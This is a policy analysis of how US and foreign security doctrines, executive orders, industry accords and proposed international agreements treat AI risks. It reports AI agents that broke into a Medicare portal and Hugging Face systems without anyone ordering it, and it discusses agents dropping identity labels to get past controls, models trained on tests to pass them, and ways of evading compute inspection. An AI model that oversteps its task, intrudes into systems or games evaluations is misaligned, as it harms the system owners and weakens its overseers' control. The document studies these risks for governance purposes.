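Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 deals with models that are good at hacking. According to the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. PPC Land's *Trump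 signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window, and that Trump put off signing it after objections from industry.

The classified test measures what a model can do but not what it tends to do, so officials could learn that a model can take over a network and still not know whether it would try to do so without being told to. The access period also depends on a planned release, so it would not have covered the experimental model that entered the Medicare portal later that month.

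Other parts of the order would help against any intruder. Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse with industry that finds software flaws, checks them and coordinates the patches. CISA must also make defensive tools easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get. The order's section on crime tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, so it doesn't address intrusions that no person intended.

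Under voluntary access, the American government still had strong power over published models, as it showed ten days later when it recalled Claude Fable 5. But officials could examine a model before publication only if they were invited to.

### NSPM-11 and the conflict between speed and assurance

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which followed on 5 June, governs how the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other national security bodies use AI. Trump orders them to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and to assure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), omits "reliable" from this list.

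The memorandum defines a reliable system as one that performs as required under given conditions, and a robust system as one that also maintains that performance under other conditions. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues chosen objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

Testers can measure reliability and robustness, at least in the conditions they think to try. Nobody can yet confirm that a large model is steerable in this sense, because developers cannot read its objectives from its weights. Controllability depends on the staff as much as on the machine. In July, for example, OpenAI's monitor could not raise an alarm because nobody had switched it on.

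NSPM-11 replaced the Biden administration's memorandum of October 2024. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarises the earlier memorandum as combining AI safety, wider use of AI and global governance. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the new text keeps its predecessor's emphasis on human accountability but drops the requirement for several layers of review before deployment. Under Biden, developers could volunteer their models for testing at NIST, a civilian body. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that the national security agencies now do the testing and make assurance a term of the contract. A contractual standard is stronger than a voluntary one, provided the agencies can check that developers meet it.

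The timetable suggests that the government had no standard method for testing models at the start. Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing rules to get new models quickly. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had the same 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. An agency could therefore meet its purchasing deadline before anyone had approved the methods for testing what it bought.

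Even with good methods, thorough testing takes longer than the January strategy allows. Suppose a team has ten realistic test set-ups, each running two-hour missions around the clock. The team completes 120 runs a day, or 3,600 in 30 days. If none fails, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,200. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 runs without a failure, which would take 250 days. By then the developer may well have released a successor, and the team would have to start again.

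Supporters of fast deployment can argue that soldiers also discover faults by using a system, and that a model provides no protection while it is still being tested. This argument is good for a program that summarises maintenance manuals, where a person can correct a bad answer the next morning, but poor for one that selects targets. A department could meet the 30-day goal for low-risk uses and allow more time for the rest. The memorandum allows this, since it calls for agencies to choose technologies suited to their intended use.

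The memorandum addresses unintended behaviour only indirectly. It defines AI incident response as dealing with "performance degradation" or loss of data, including malfunctions and hostile attacks. It is unclear whether this definition covers the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were working unusually well at something nobody had asked them to do.

Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads are accountable for meeting its obligations on free speech, surveillance and civil liberties. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses these assurances as lip service. The memorandum does not specify who is responsible when a system exceeds its orders, although the general rules of the chain of command still apply. Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous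 weapons, which would be the natural place for such a rule.

The rules for suppliers are stricter. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, including its rule against remote shutdown, but agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It treats AI as a hazard more plainly than any other American text at presidential level. Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the companies' promise that their models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

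Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the arrangement. Unlike Executive Order 14409, the accord covers models in training as well as those near release, so it would have applied to the agents in both the Medicare and Hugging Face cases.

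The accord is not legally binding, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An AI company can therefore pick an evaluator with easy tests, and outsiders would have no way to compare its result with a competitor's. Companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, but American law makes those auditors follow common standards, and a public board has inspected their work since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The signatories did acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law.

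The White House added dates after a meeting on 3 December. It said that the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Board committees will "aim" to hold a first compliance review by 31 January as well.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy on AI and is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the director of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and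 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The choice of Clayton gives the intelligence agencies a prominent role. These agencies had sought more influence over the evaluation of advanced models, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to recommend what the federal government should oversee. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the Force will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and system failures, and how they could respond under their existing powers. This review could fill a gap, since no federal rule required OpenAI to tell the government about the Medicare breach. But Clayton has described the danger mainly as losing a race.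 "The risk of not being first is high," he said, because it increases the risks from adversaries.

The Justice Department's task force, announced on 5 November, keeps to the older idea that the threat is misuse of AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes its aim of preventing misuse by foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct.

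The two American texts that deal most directly with unintended actions, the accord and the October incident practices, are voluntary, but Congress could change that. In July, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a categorical ban on AI in decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. The committee left out a separate proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

### What American practitioners expect

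*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%, and answers clustered at both extremes, so the median does not represent a shared view. Still, 87% put the chance at 10% or more.

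Most respondents do not seem to equate losing control with disaster. Only one in four put the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10% or more. But of those who estimated both the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk they would accept, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

All of the survey's respondents were based in the United States, and 87% had worked for its government. The institute found them through professional contacts and other participants' suggestions, so people already worried about AI may be overrepresented. Fewer than a third of the 350 people it invited took part. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, campaigns against developing superintelligence without proof that it is safe. The 33% figure therefore can't be taken as the opinion of security officials worldwide, or even of American ones, though none of this shows that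 the answers are wrong.

The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, so the high estimates cannot have been a reaction to the summer's disclosures. Opinions may have shifted since.

Practitioners have no special ability to forecast AI, but they know their own agencies, so their answers about institutions are more useful than their forecasts. Asked about the main gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% of respondents chose the speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. When asked whether operators could notice that an agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48% said it depended entirely on implementation and 26% thought it difficult or impossible. Misuse by adversaries still ranked first among the threats, with 72% of respondents placing it in their top three, compared with 39% for people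 gradually handing over control to AI.

### Other large powers and alliances

China's first white paper on national security, published in May 2025, sets out a "holistic" idea of security that rests on the Communist Party's hold on power and extends to food, data and AI. That September, a Chinese standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists loss of human control as a risk and makes preventing it a guiding principle. The framework is only guidance, and China's binding rules on generative AI exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. The rules would therefore not cover a Chinese counterpart of the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal, much as Executive Order 14409 did not cover the OpenAI agent.

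Russia's 2021 National Security Strategy lists AI among the technologies the country must develop and calls for its use in information security. The separate 2019 national AI strategy more openly describes the workings of neural networks as extremely hard to interpret, and warns that this lowers trust and could hold the technology back. Russian planners thus saw the problem early but treated it as an obstacle to adoption.

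A 2022 British Ministry of Defence policy requires people who work with a military AI system to understand it appropriately, and requires designers to build in ways for them to do so. A November 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, turned the policy into rules for the ministry and the armed forces. The word "appropriately" leaves commanders a good deal of discretion, and the ministry cannot make a foreign developer explain a model that the developer does not understand either.

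NATO adopted principles for military AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. Under these principles, allies agreed to maintain the ability to disengage or switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour. This is a political commitment, which each ally carries out under its own rules.

The EU has placed the most extensive legal obligations on AI developers. Under its AI Act, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include loss of human control over a model. The act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because national security remains the responsibility of member states. A European defence ministry may therefore know more about the risks of a commercial chatbot than about those of a model that a contractor built only for the armed forces.

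India has long had no published national security strategy. In its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, the government lists loss of control as a risk but prefers innovation to restraint and relies on existing laws and voluntary measures. Since October 2024, India's armed forces have had a separate framework for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy.

Japan's 2022 National Security Strategy treats AI as one of the advanced technologies changing warfare. In October 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced that her government would revise the document by the end of 2026. A law passed in May 2025 lets Japanese authorities disable servers abroad that are being used for serious cyberattacks. This power could also work against a runaway AI agent, because officials must find the machine but do not first have to prove what its owner intended. They would still have to justify the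 operation under international law.

Australia's 2024 National Defence Strategy aims to prevent an attacker from succeeding, and treats AI largely as a technology to develop with the United States and Britain. The government did not promise new rules for AI companies until the Medicare breach prompted it to.

### Small states and states that buy their AI

Singapore has practised total defence since 1984, on the principle that an attack may target the whole of society, so every part of society has a role in defence. In 2019 the government added digital defence to the original five pillars, which are military, civil, economic, social and psychological. Since 2024 it has held national exercises in which schools and businesses practise coping with power cuts and online deception. In January 2026 it published a voluntary framework for AI agents that covers unauthorised actions. Under the framework,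 organisations should limit an agent's tools and access in advance, and people remain accountable for what the agent does.

Finland organises its security around the functions that society must keep going in any crisis, including the economy, public services and the population's ability to cope. Officials and companies plan together for the loss of any of these functions, whatever the cause. Planners who have prepared a hospital to work without its network do not need to know whether a hostile state or a faulty AI model brought the network down. But the approach costs money every year and works best where citizens trust the authorities enough to take part.

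Kenya is a developing country that has quickly become a digital society. In July 2023, junk traffic disrupted eCitizen, a portal Kenyans use to reach more than 5,000 government services. The country's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 prioritizes domestic infrastructure, data and research, partly to reduce dependence on foreign technology. These aims are sensible but will take years to achieve, and in the meantime, government offices that can still issue permits on paper protect Kenyans more.

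In 2024, Brazil's government announced an AI plan worth about 23 billion reais, with similar hopes of technological independence. An AI bill passed by its Senate that December would require developers and users to report serious incidents, but would exempt systems used only for national defence.

In April 2022, criminals disabled the finance ministry's tax and customs systems in Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on his first day in office the following month, using a power designed mainly for natural disasters. The government could use this power without identifying a foreign state as the attacker, and a later government could use it if an AI agent caused such damage.

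In the table, "silent" means that the text does not address the point specifically.

| Text | AI mainly as | Unintended behaviour | Who is responsible | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Strategy, 2025 | Asset | Silent | Silent | Guides the executive branch |
| Pentagon AI strategy, 2026 | Asset | Accepts the risk for the sake of speed | One leader per flagship project, for delivery | Orders within the Pentagon |
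| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Asset and attacker's tool | Silent | People who commit crimes with AI | Orders to agencies, voluntary for developers |
| NSPM-11, 2026 | Asset | Indirectly, through control and malfunctions | Commanders and agency heads, for civil liberties | Orders to agencies, and contracts for suppliers |
| White House accord, 2026 | Asset and hazard | Yes, including unintended hacking | Companies and their boards | Nothing |
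| China's AI safety framework, 2025 | Asset and hazard | Yes, including loss of control | Developers, providers and users | Nothing in the framework itself |
| Russia's security strategy, 2021 | Asset | Silent | Silent | Guides state bodies |
| UK military AI directive, 2024 | Asset | Yes, as unintended harm | Named people in the chain of command | Rules for the ministry and armed forces |
| NATO AI strategy, 2024 | Asset and enemy's weapon | Yes, with a way to switch systems off | People, under national rules | Political commitment |
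| EU AI Act, 2024 | Hazard | Yes | Developers and users | Law, except for defence and national security |
| India's AI guidelines, 2025 | Asset | Yes, as loss of control | Developers and users, according to their role | Nothing new |
| Japan's security strategy, 2022 | Asset | Silent | Silent | Guides the government |
| Australia's defence strategy, 2024 | Asset | Silent | Silent | Guides the government |
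| Singapore's framework for agents, 2026 | Asset and hazard | Yes | Organisations and the people who oversee agents | Nothing |
| Kenya's AI strategy, 2025 | Asset | Concentrates on bias, privacy and misuse | Government, for carrying it out | Nothing |
| Brazil's AI bill, as the Senate passed it in 2024 | Hazard to people's rights | Yes, through incident reports | Developers and users | Would be law if enacted, except for defence |

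The general security strategies in the table contain the least about AI's own behaviour. The more detailed texts come from defence ministries, standards bodies and regulators, whose rules seldom apply outside their own field. A prime minister who consults the national strategy during an incident may find nothing about the problem, even when another department has a directive that describes it well.

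### The case against a new doctrine

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles electricity more than a new species. They argued that inventions change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to them, which usually takes decades, and that companies and regulators can keep control in that time by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. They want governments to invest in resilience, and they oppose confining powerful models to a few trusted organisations because this concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

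Another objection concerns the word "security". In 1998 the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how leaders "securitise" an issue by presenting it as a threat to survival, which justifies measures outside normal politics. There are some examples in AI policy. The United States uses a classified test to decide which models count as dangerously good at hacking, and NSPM-11 called for a classified annex. Australia has withheld its review of the Medicare breach. If a weakness in a model becomes a state secret, the hospitals that use the model may not hear of it. Officials who see AI as a race may also follow Clayton's reasoning and conclude that the remedy for risk is to move faster, and their rivals can reason the same way.

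The argument about slow adoption does not apply well to agents that overstep their tasks, though it is convincing for jobs and most public services. OpenAI's experimental model reached a government server in Australia even though no one in Australia had adopted it. A developer with one powerful internal model and an internet connection can cause harm abroad before the technology has spread. The controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would probably have prevented many of the 2026 incidents, but the companies did not apply them reliably, and the affected countries could not force the companies to do so.

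A security doctrine does not have to mean secrecy or a race. Finland and Singapore built resilience into theirs long before AI agents were a concern. Even if a doctrine leaves out AI, AI will still be part of security policy, because ministers will have to act when something goes wrong. The American government had to improvise when it recalled Fable 5. A published rule on when and how it may recall a model would at least have let customers prepare.

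The objection to securitisation remains strong against particular measures. A government can keep a working exploit secret and still disclose that a model is unsafe for hospitals. It can also treat a runaway agent as an emergency without treating AI in general as a contest for survival. The case for revising doctrine is much stronger for limited changes like these than for emergency powers over the whole industry.

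### Builders and users need different revisions

States that build frontier models, chiefly the United States and China, can regulate their development directly. Their most useful revision would cover models that developers run internally, since both countries' current rules focus on what reaches the public. The government would need the right to be told about serious incidents in training, and the power to halt a run while an agent is attacking someone. It could also hold a named officer responsible for each military agent's actions, including those nobody ordered.

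These states also need a plan in case one of their companies' AI agents breaks into another country's systems. A doctrine that mentions only threats from adversaries gives officials no reason to warn an adversary about such an intrusion. If American officials learned that an American company's agent had broken into a Chinese laboratory's systems, they would have to decide within hours whether to tell Beijing, what evidence to share and who may share it.

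States that only use frontier models cannot inspect the training or stop a training run. They gain more from knowing which of their services depend on which model, keeping their own logs for longer than the usual 90 days, and practising how to work without AI. Making notification a legal condition of selling AI in the country may help, but a small market has little leverage. Kenya or Costa Rica would do better to adopt the same terms as their neighbours, so that companies face one large market. Building a national frontier model would use up money that most of these states need for the simpler measures.

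Several countries fall between the two groups. Britain has considerable expertise and tests models from other countries, but it needs the developers' consent to do so. India has engineers and a huge market, which give it more bargaining power than most users. These countries can offer access to their market or their testers in exchange for information that smaller countries would not get. They could then pass some of it on.

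Officials need permission to treat an attack as serious before they know who, if anyone, intended it, whether or not their state builds AI models. Granting this permission takes little work. In many countries, it may only require changing a few sentences in an emergency plan so that a minister can release money and staff because of the damage done, as Costa Rica did in 2022.

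## Agreements between states on AI risks

Suppose a Californian company builds a model, a data centre in Malaysia runs it, a Brazilian firm uses it as an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a hospital in Kenya. California can make the developer report the incident, but only to a Californian office. Malaysia can order the data centre to stop the agent if someone identifies it. Brazil can question the firm. Kenya has no direct authority over the developer, the data centre or the firm. Better laws in one of these places would not oblige the others to help, so Kenya needs an agreement between states.

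Such agreements become harder to reach and to enforce as they require governments to disclose more.

| Agreement | What a party must disclose | What others can check | How a party could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency contact | A contact point and, during a crisis, the problem | Whether somebody answers | Not answering, or calling to mislead |
| Incident notification | What happened, when, to whom and why | Traces on the victim's systems | Staying silent, or calling an attack an accident |
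| Shared testing standards | Test methods and results | Results for models that outsiders can run | Training a model on the tests, or submitting a different model |
| Limits on development or use | Chips and training runs, or the role of AI in weapons | Large data centres and some chip sales, but little about military software | Hiding chips, splitting up training or ignoring the limit in wartime |

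### Emergency contact between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "SI" and the Chinese one uses "AI". The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what the two sides would share.

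An emergency line costs little and reveals few secrets, but it only works if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. An AI channel needs both diplomats and people who can interpret technical evidence, because the first call may concern an AI agent that is still moving between networks.

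China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including it in the trade talks meant that senior officials, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, led it, but also tied AI safety to a trade relationship that often breaks down. On 16 November, the United States restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. An emergency channel would be more dependable if neither side could suspend it in a tariff dispute.

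The governments had promised another exchange by November. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both had confirmed it for 27 November, but it is unclear whether the exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and AI was on the agenda.

### Rules for warships that met at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, cut across each other's paths and aimed their guns at each other. In May 1967, the US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea near an American aircraft carrier. Neither government wanted a war to start this way, and in May 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow.

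The agreement required ships to keep well clear of each other and signal their intentions, and it barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. Each navy had to give several days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or weapons. After a collision, the two sides exchanged information through naval attachés, and naval officers met every year to review the incidents.

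Dangerous encounters became less frequent but did not stop. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea during a dispute over whether the Americans could sail through Soviet territorial waters. The 1972 agreement covered only the high seas, so it did not settle that question.

Much of this could work for AI. The two navies agreed on conduct without first agreeing on whose fleet should be larger, and a captain could object to a dangerous turn without proving what the other captain had intended. Specialists also met regularly, so they knew each other before a crisis. The United States and China already hold such meetings on maritime military safety, most recently in Shanghai, according to Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Similar meetings on AI could bring together the people who investigate intrusions,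 and the two countries could agree on a few rules, such as keeping agents under test away from each other's hospitals and nuclear systems.

Naval signals are harder to adapt to AI agents. An agent could carry a digital label naming its operator, as a warship flies a flag, but an agent trying to get past a security control may drop or falsify the label. Navies also belong to states and their captains generally follow orders, whereas private companies run most AI agents and cannot guarantee that the agents will obey. Both crews see a collision at sea, but after an AI intrusion, the developer may hold the only record of what the agent was trying to do.

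### Incident notification and the lesson of Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, a worker at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant set off a radiation alarm, and Swedish officials soon suspected an accident in the Soviet Union. Moscow announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion. By September, states had negotiated and adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

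A country that joins the convention must "forthwith" notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), any state that an accident may physically affect. It must report the nature, time and exact location of the accident, and then the cause, the size of the release, the likely course of events and any protective measures. The duty also covers accidents at private companies under the state's jurisdiction. It applies as soon as a harmful release across a border is likely, regardless of fault. Every party keeps a contact point available around the clock. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

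A similar convention for AI could adopt nearly all of this. Such a convention would have required the United States to warn Australia about the Medicare breach once American officials knew of it, even though nobody intended the breach and a private company ran the agent. Military AI agents would probably be exempt, as nuclear weapons were.

Nuclear accidents differ from AI incidents mainly because radiation crosses borders and neighbouring states can measure it. Suppose a government would lose 10 units of trade and reputation by admitting an incident, and 50 if it were caught hiding one. It would expect to lose less by hiding the incident if the chance of discovery were below 20%. Discovery is almost certain after a large nuclear accident, whereas Services Australia did not notice the Medicare breach. Governments also cannot report incidents they do not know about, so notification between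 states depends on domestic laws that require companies to search their records and report.

States do not always admit to a radioactive release, even when other countries detect it. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible.

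Experts disagree about what the US-China channel should cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to a website in either country could trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. The lower threshold would produce more early warnings, but also more embarrassing calls to a rival about trivial events.

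A spy agency could also abuse a notification system. If investigators discovered one of its intrusions, its government could falsely report that a runaway AI agent was responsible and apologise. The agreement would therefore need to specify which records the reporting state must hand over, but states would hesitate to share any that reveal how their best models break into networks.

### Shared tests and the United Nations

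Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

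Even rival states could agree on how to report tests of AI models. If one country's testers give a model ten times as many attempts as another's do, their scores are not comparable. A standard could require both countries to publish the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget. Neither would have to reveal a model's weights.

Sharing the test questions is more delicate, because a good hacking test reveals what its designers worry about, and a developer that has the questions can train a model to pass. Foreign experts who tested a closed model could not be sure that the company had given them the version it uses internally.

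Governments can build on existing cooperation. Since November 2024, AI testing bodies from nine countries and the EU have worked together in a network. Its founding members include the United States, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China.

The UN is trying to include all states. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise AI research once a year. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel does not cover military uses of AI and cannot compel companies to hand over records.

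China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. The Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, can each veto them.

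### Promises about military use

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to disclose anything, and satellites cannot show whether a person or a program would make such a decision. An officer or legislator can still cite the statement against a proposal to automate a launch decision. The statement does not cover AI used for early warning or advice.

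Bessent described a broader understanding after the Shenzhen summit, but he gave two versions of it in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. An air-defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles would violate the first version but probably not the second.

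So far, the understanding is known only from one minister's description of a conversation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit included it. In China's account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control but does not mention weapons. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained this or how anyone would monitor compliance.

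Wider agreements have lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the next text, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of 20 principles. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both declined, even though the principles were not binding.

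### Limits on training

Some proposals would limit how fast companies develop AI, including the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, and Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published that September. The essay proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, which a company can take alone, but the other two require agreement from competitors or governments.

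States that want to slow AI development would first have to decide whether to limit the growth of computing power or its total amount. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power for training and China has 50. If both may double their capacity every year, the American lead stays at two to one. If both must stop at 200, China can eventually catch up. The leading state will therefore tend to prefer a limit on growth, and the other a common ceiling, even if both sincerely want to slow down.

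Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, because training a large model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ calculations. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and might achieve 40% of that in practice. A run at the limit would need 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of chip time, or about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts. A single site of that size is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies.

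Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors can check whether the records match the training the developer declared. Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips. If a developer secretly used 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden training run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time.

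This works only for chips that inspectors know about. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by Hindustan Times, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. Inspectors who counted only legally acquired chips inside China would have missed almost two fifths of that computing power. The November restrictions aim to close both routes, but they also give China a reason to hide what remains.

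A developer could split a training run among ten sites that draw 4 megawatts each and would look like ordinary data centres. Training across distant sites is slower, but researchers are improving the methods. Chips that serve customers can also generate practice problems and answers for training another model, so inspectors would have to distinguish the two uses without reading customers' data. Most chips in use today lack tamper-proof hardware for recording how they are used, so owners could falsify the records.

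Better training methods would weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a training run that took 29,000 chips would take about 3,200 after two years. States would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary companies and universities under inspection.

Current techniques could make a very large secret training project difficult and expensive, but they could not rule out smaller ones. Whether that is enough depends on how much advantage a state could gain before others noticed.

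### Whether AI arms control would be a mistake

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that an agreement would constrain the United States while China cheated. They say American courts would make companies comply, whereas the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese organisations did not. They think China supports international rules partly because it intends to gain an advantage by cheating, and partly because it is behind in models and chips and would benefit from slowing the leader.

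Dodge and Hochberg doubt that anyone could inspect AI. Officials can count missiles under a nuclear treaty, they argue, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with no change an inspector could see. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and that they then edited that section.

They want the United States to deny rivals chips, chip-making machines, cloud access and expertise rather than seek a treaty. They cite estimates that the US advantage in these areas will last five to ten years, and acknowledge that some of these resources get past current controls. Their proposal is in tension with their claim that computing power is unsuitable for inspection, since export controls also require officials to know where chips go. But the two tasks differ, because the United States can control a sale from its own territory,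 while an inspector would need access to Chinese data centres.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, make the case for arms control. They credit past treaties between enemies with limiting missile defences, reducing the number of warheads on missiles and eliminating whole classes of nuclear weapons. Negotiators also solved difficult inspection problems. A 1987 US-Soviet treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Experts built a detector that told the two missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

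Fujimoto and Benz concede that no such detector exists for AI. Interpretability tools cannot yet provide evidence that experts on both sides would accept, and AI changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate. They think it may be too early for formal limits and suggest first building confidence through transparency and cooperation. Recent experience with nuclear arms control is not encouraging, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

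History also supports one of Dodge and Hochberg's points better than their argument about inspection does. Other governments knew about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. Even perfect monitoring of data centres would be similarly ineffective if no state were prepared to respond.

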